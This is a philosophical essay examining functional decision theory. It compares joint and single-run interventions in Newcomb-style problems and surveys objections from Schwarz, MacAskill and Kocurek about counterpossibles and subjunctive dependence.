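An accurate model that includes F helps a player only if her decision amounts to setting F. Whether it does depends on what she means when she asks, "What if f returned 0?" She could mean that this run returns 0, that every run of f returns 0, or that the mathematical value f(x) is 0, where x is the problem she faces.

Suppose that f(x) is 1. In the single-run setting do(A=0), this run returns 0 instead, and in the joint setting do(P=0, A=0), every run does. A technician could physically bring about the first setting by overwriting one register and the second by overwriting two. But the value of f(x) is a mathematical fact, so if it is 1, it cannot be 0, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot be 7337.

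In the two-run model, changing every run of f and changing f(x) lead to the same payoff. They have different effects when something depends on f(x) without running f. Suppose the predictor reads f's text instead of running it, proves the theorem "f returns 1 on this problem" and fills the box. The player's run is then the only run of f.

| Supposition, when f actually returns 1 | Payoff if the predictor ran f | Payoff if the predictor proved what f returns |
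|---|---|---|
| this run returns 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| every run of f returns 0 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| f(x) is 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The bottom right figure depends on the assumption that the predictor would have proved the opposite theorem if f(x) had been 0. The assumption is natural but hard to spell out, because every line of the actual proof follows from axioms or earlier lines. Some axiom or rule would have to be different, and it is unclear which.

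On the function criterion, one might count the predictor's conclusion as a return value and add it to the cell. A joint setting would then overwrite the conclusion too, and the box would be empty, but the proof on the page would still be a valid proof that f returns 1. Other programs can also depend on f(x) without computing it. Suppose f and an unrelated program g both return 1 on this problem, and a machine proves that they return the same value and prints "same". Overwriting every run of f would not change the printout, but if f(x) were 0 and g still returned 1, the machine would print "different".

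### What functional decision theory asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares want the player to suppose that f(x) itself is different. They accept that she must then reason about counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" clause could not be true. Their predictor doesn't have to run f and might instead work from a mental model of the player or from notes on scratch paper.

Subjunctive dependence is meant to be broader than causation and narrower than correlation. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens, may have no relevant common cause, but their answers to the same sum still depend subjunctively on the same function. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, causally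 or subjunctively, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

In the formal version, the player has a probability distribution over the variables in her model and a graph of what depends on what. F stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given that same model and what she has observed. She picks the a that maximises

E[U | do(F=a)].

The model therefore contains a variable that refers to the model itself. This is harmless because she can name her procedure's output before she knows what it is.

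The recommendation then depends on what the graph connects to F. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns what would be the case if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. They call learning the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that many predictors run only an approximation of the player's algorithm, so the theory also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough.

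Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But a mathematician considering such a conjecture does not know whether it is true, just as a player who has not finished running f does not know what it will return. The functional player has to work out what would follow if f returned 0 even when she is almost certain that it returns 1.

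### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse causal decision theory of relying on impossible interventions. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and a causal player takes both boxes and leaves with 1,000 dollars. If someone asks what she would have got by taking one box, she answers "nothing", because she holds the prediction fixed. She is therefore imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

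Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. He says that when they ask what would happen if the player took one box, they consider a scenario in which her decision function outputs "one box", not one in which it outputs "two boxes" and she takes one anyway.

The two-run model gives a further reason to doubt the charge. In the context T=0, do(A=1) overrides the equation A = T, which a technician can do. The joint setting do(P=1, A=1) overrides two such equations. If overriding the output of a working machine makes a scenario impossible, joint settings are impossible too. Changing f(x) would leave both machines working but contradict mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both theories' scenarios contain impossibilities, and say the only difference is practical, since players who use their theory end up richer.

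### The argument for choosing by F

The case for comparing do(F=1) with do(F=0) has three premises:

1. F is a valid abstraction of the runs under joint settings.
2. By deciding, the player fixes what every run of f returns.
3. A player should compare her options by the effects of what her decision fixes.

F is a valid abstraction in this sense if the runs agree in every context and the only settings that count are those of the whole cell. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that the player sets every run. The predictor's run ended before hers began, and its output is in a register she cannot affect, so her decision sets only her own run. An engineer could check this by changing a number in the player's machine halfway through its run, which might change A but would not change P.

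A functional decision theorist can reply that to decide is to let f finish its calculation, and that undisturbed runs always match. The engineer's experiment stops f from finishing, so it does not imitate a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The payoffs are the same as in the two-run model, with "cooperate" for 1 and "defect" for 0. Each twin knows that the other reasons as she does, and thinks, "The question is how this very course of reasoning should conclude."

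But the causal decision theorist already accepts that undisturbed runs match, since the two-run model predicts it. "Fixes" can mean that A=1 guarantees P=1, or that the player brings P=1 about. If it only means a guarantee, she does fix every run, but it is no longer clear that she should compare her options by what she fixes. For example, if a lesion always causes both smoking and cancer, smoking guarantees cancer, yet functional decision theorists still recommend smoking. If "fixes" means that she brings P=1 about, the premise needs more support.

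Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two theories' ideas of control. If the player's machine is deterministic, she could not have acted differently either, yet causal decision theorists let her imagine different acts and choose the best. They argue that any principled objection to her controlling what f returns everywhere would also show that she does not control what it returns here. This answers objections based on determinism, but not the objection from the engineer's experiment, in which a change inside the player's machine affects A and never P.

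The results of the player's choices also support setting F. In a case that *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes from Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether the player will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for her there. The prediction is perfect unless she pays $1 for a truly random coin and uses it to pick the city. She values survival at $1,000. If she holds Death's location fixed, at least one city has a 50% chance or better of being safe, so going there seems to be worth at least $500, compared with $499 for using the coin. She therefore doesn't buy the coin, and she dies. If she sets F instead, Death's location changes with her choice, so each city is worth $0 and she buys the coin.

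Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not think their theory gets such cases wrong, and that "doing better" depends on what one compares. He grants that selfish players who follow functional decision theory often end up richer on average across a population. But among players who face the same boxes with the same contents, those who take both always get 1,000 dollars more. Neither measure is neutral between the theories. The population average compares the pair (1,1) with (0,0), as joint settings do, while holding the contents fixed compares (1,1) with (1,0), as single-run settings do.

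MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which choosing by F looks disastrous. A player must take the left box or pay 100 dollars to take the right box. A predictor simulated her and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The player sees a bomb in the left box. If her algorithm had returned "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save 100 dollars, so functional decision theory tells her to take the left box, even though the bomb will burn her to death. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell a player who knows the result of each option to pick the option with the best result.

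One reply to MacAskill is that he does not specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, its run has a different input from the player's, and the two runs belong to different variables. The player can then take the right box when she sees a bomb without changing the prediction. The objection works only if the simulation sees a bomb too. Abram Demski defends taking the left box even in that case, because it is the best policy when judged before the player sees anything, using the probabilities that define the problem.

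### The list of interventions carries the dispute

Whether F can replace P and A depends on the list of allowed interventions, which the definitions of abstraction leave to the modeller.

| Interventions on the list | Can F replace P and A? | What the player compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| settings of A alone | no | do(A=1) and do(A=0) | both boxes |
| joint settings | yes | do(F=1) and do(F=0) | one box |
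| both | no | undecided until she knows which kind her decision is | undecided |

The argument for F can easily become circular. F passes because the list contains only joint settings, but the modeller limits the list to those by assuming that the player sets F. Restricting the list to variables the player controls does not help, because the two sides dispute what she controls. The dominance argument for two-boxing, that taking both boxes earns 1,000 dollars more whatever the prediction, has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and the one used here holds the prediction fixed, which is already to assume single-run settings.

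A player who only wants a reason to take one box doesn't need F, because evidential decision theory ranks the options the same way without merging anything.

The evidential and functional players disagree about a case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A rumour says that the player's house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it is infested and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is clean, so the evidential player pays. The functional player refuses, because her algorithm's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses are infested, a policy of paying costs 10,990 dollars on average, and a policy of refusing costs 10,000.

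An evidential player can reach the second answer too, if she evaluates whole policies and ignores the letter's arrival. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls this updateless evidential decision theory and describes it as probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The updateless theory needs only data on which policies go with which outcomes. The two theories seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers doubt are well defined.

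### Two calculators with opposite signs

Even if the player sets every run of f, she needs to know which runs those are. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. The foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum if "−" has its usual meaning abroad, but it computes the sum, like the ordinary one, if "−" marks positive numbers there. MacAskill thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. He concludes that it is indeterminate whether a predictor runs the player's algorithm, and therefore also what functional decision theory recommends.

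The sign doesn't affect whether the runs can be merged. Suppose the predictor's machine reverses its output, so that P = 1 − T, and the predictor fills the box when P is 0. If the merge map treats P=0 as "one box", F is 1 when P=0 and A=1, with a payoff of 1,000,000, and 0 when P=1 and A=0, with a payoff of 1,000. If the map instead requires P and A to be equal, F never has a value, because they differ in both contexts. The modeller can therefore find the mapping that works without asking what anyone means by "−".

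The choice of cell is harder, because a model that omits the reversed machine also passes. MacAskill adds that if a process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the player's algorithm, the economy would also change whenever she supposed a different output. Demski replies that the problems behind this indeterminacy also affect other decision theories. Evidential decision theory, for instance, has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions.

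A predictor may also use nothing like the player's algorithm. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the player comes from. The prediction is then outside the cell, and the functional player takes both boxes. If someone turned this predictor, in tiny steps, into one that simulates the player, the recommendation would have to switch at some step. Causal decision theory has such jumps too, since a tiny change can decide whether a wire connects the player's choice to the box. An engineer can test whether the wire conducts, but there is no comparable test for whether a rough model of the player is close enough to count as a run of f.

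### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz asks why the player should suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That supposition is possible, because such agents could exist. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* by distinguishing two readings of "the player's algorithm returns 0". On the first, f, the algorithm she actually has, returns 0, which is impossible if f returns 1. On the second, whichever algorithm she has returns 0, which is possible because she could have had a different one. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to recommend taking one box, and that it suits most people, who do not know which algorithm they follow. The first reading matters only for an agent who is certain that she runs f and would remain certain whatever it returned, as might be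 true of an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

In the two-run model, the possible reading means supposing a different program text, with T=0 instead of T=1. The player then has to say whether the predictor's copy of the text also differs. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal for this reason. A player who imagines using another decision function must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the other one. So under the possible reading she must still choose between a joint setting and a single-run setting.

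Schwarz raises a logical problem for agents who do need the impossible reading. Mathematicians who assume a falsehood to refute it accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if f(x) were 0, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The player's probabilities would also break the usual rules, because she would be certain that f(x) is 0 while being certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that f(x) is 1.

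Kocurek answers the objection about probabilities by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. In the agent's language, "f returns 1" and "f does not return 1" might both be certain. But the agent's "not" need not mean what the theorist's does, so the theorist can treat these as two separate sentences and describe the agent with probabilities that obey the ordinary rules. On this view, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting some of one's words. Kocurek admits that this theory is incomplete because it does not determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. Joint settings avoid the problem because do(P=0, A=0) is a physical intervention with ordinary probabilities, whatever f(x) is.

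Schwarz also asks what the player may hold fixed. Suppose f returns 1 on this problem and 0 on another. If it returned 0 on this one, it might no longer return 0 on the other, and the player might then choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in the other problem. A model with one variable for each input implies that the other output stays the same. This is correct if someone overwrites the registers in every run on this problem, but it may be wrong if someone edits the program's text, because the same lines of code can handle both problems.

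His most awkward case doesn't require supposing anything impossible. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist, and his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that the father's decision was a run of the same algorithm, and assume that if it wasn't, the father would have had his son anyway. Then do(F="children") is worth 60 and do(F="no children") is worth 100(1 − r), so the functional player has children if r is above 0.4. A causal player sets only his own run, so he compares 60 with 100 and has no children.

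A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the case is inconsistent if every son must decide as his father did, because the reasoning then regresses endlessly through the generations. Schwarz answers that he meant only that a son probably decides as his father did, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which functional players do better in that version. They do better on average only if the average includes sons who were never born.

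### Attempts to define a logical intervention

Mechanised causal graphs make it clearer where the impossible supposition makes a difference. Each ordinary variable in such a graph has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the player's decision rule. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a player and her twin have identical source code. A physical intervention on the player's rule changes what her copy of the code compiles to but not her twin's, whereas a logical intervention changes how the code compiles in all cases.

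| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal, choosing an act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| causal, choosing a rule without regard to what she sees | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the paper's graph for Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the player's rule, so even a physical change to the rule changes the prediction. The twins share only their source code, so a causal player who changes her own rule still defects. The two-run model has the same structure as the twins' dilemma, with one text and two separate runs.

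A researcher could learn the effects of an act by randomly assigning acts to similar players, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignment. She could test a joint setting similarly, by overwriting the output of every run. But no experiment can change what a program returns everywhere while its text, the language and the machines stay the same. The paper's objection that functional players have no way to learn what they need to know therefore applies to changes in f(x), not to joint settings.

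One could also look for logical dependence the way statisticians look for common causes. Before anyone runs f, a player can assign probabilities to what it returns, what the predictor concludes and what she will do. If the predictor's conclusion and her act are correlated, but independent given f(x), then f(x) might be their common cause in the logical graph. However, a chain from the conclusion to f(x) to the act fits the same pattern. And once she has worked out f(x), she has no uncertainty left and therefore no correlation to examine, so she has to reconstruct her earlier uncertainty.

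The player may also have to forget what she has seen. The physical effects of her act come after she decides, so she cannot have observed them yet. But whether the transparent box is full depends on F(full), and she may already see that it is full. If she keeps that observation while supposing that F(full) is 0, she will conclude that taking both boxes earns her 1,001,000 dollars. A different approach would measure how much a proof of one fact shortens the proof of another. The player could apply this measure to facts she already knows, but it would still have to produce the graphs that functional decision theorists draw by intuition.

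A more modest option is to replace logical causation with computational causation. On this view, only the physical process of running a program has effects. The function f summarizes what that process would return on each input, so it cannot cause the process's output. Running f and proving a theorem about f are then different processes, even if they always agree. The player now supposes that every run of f returns something different, rather than that f(x) itself is different, and engineers can carry out that intervention and test its effects. But if the predictor uses a proof to decide whether to fill the box, the proof's conclusion lies outside the cell, so changing the runs does not change it. The player then takes both boxes, the predictor proves that she will, and she leaves with 1,000 dollars.
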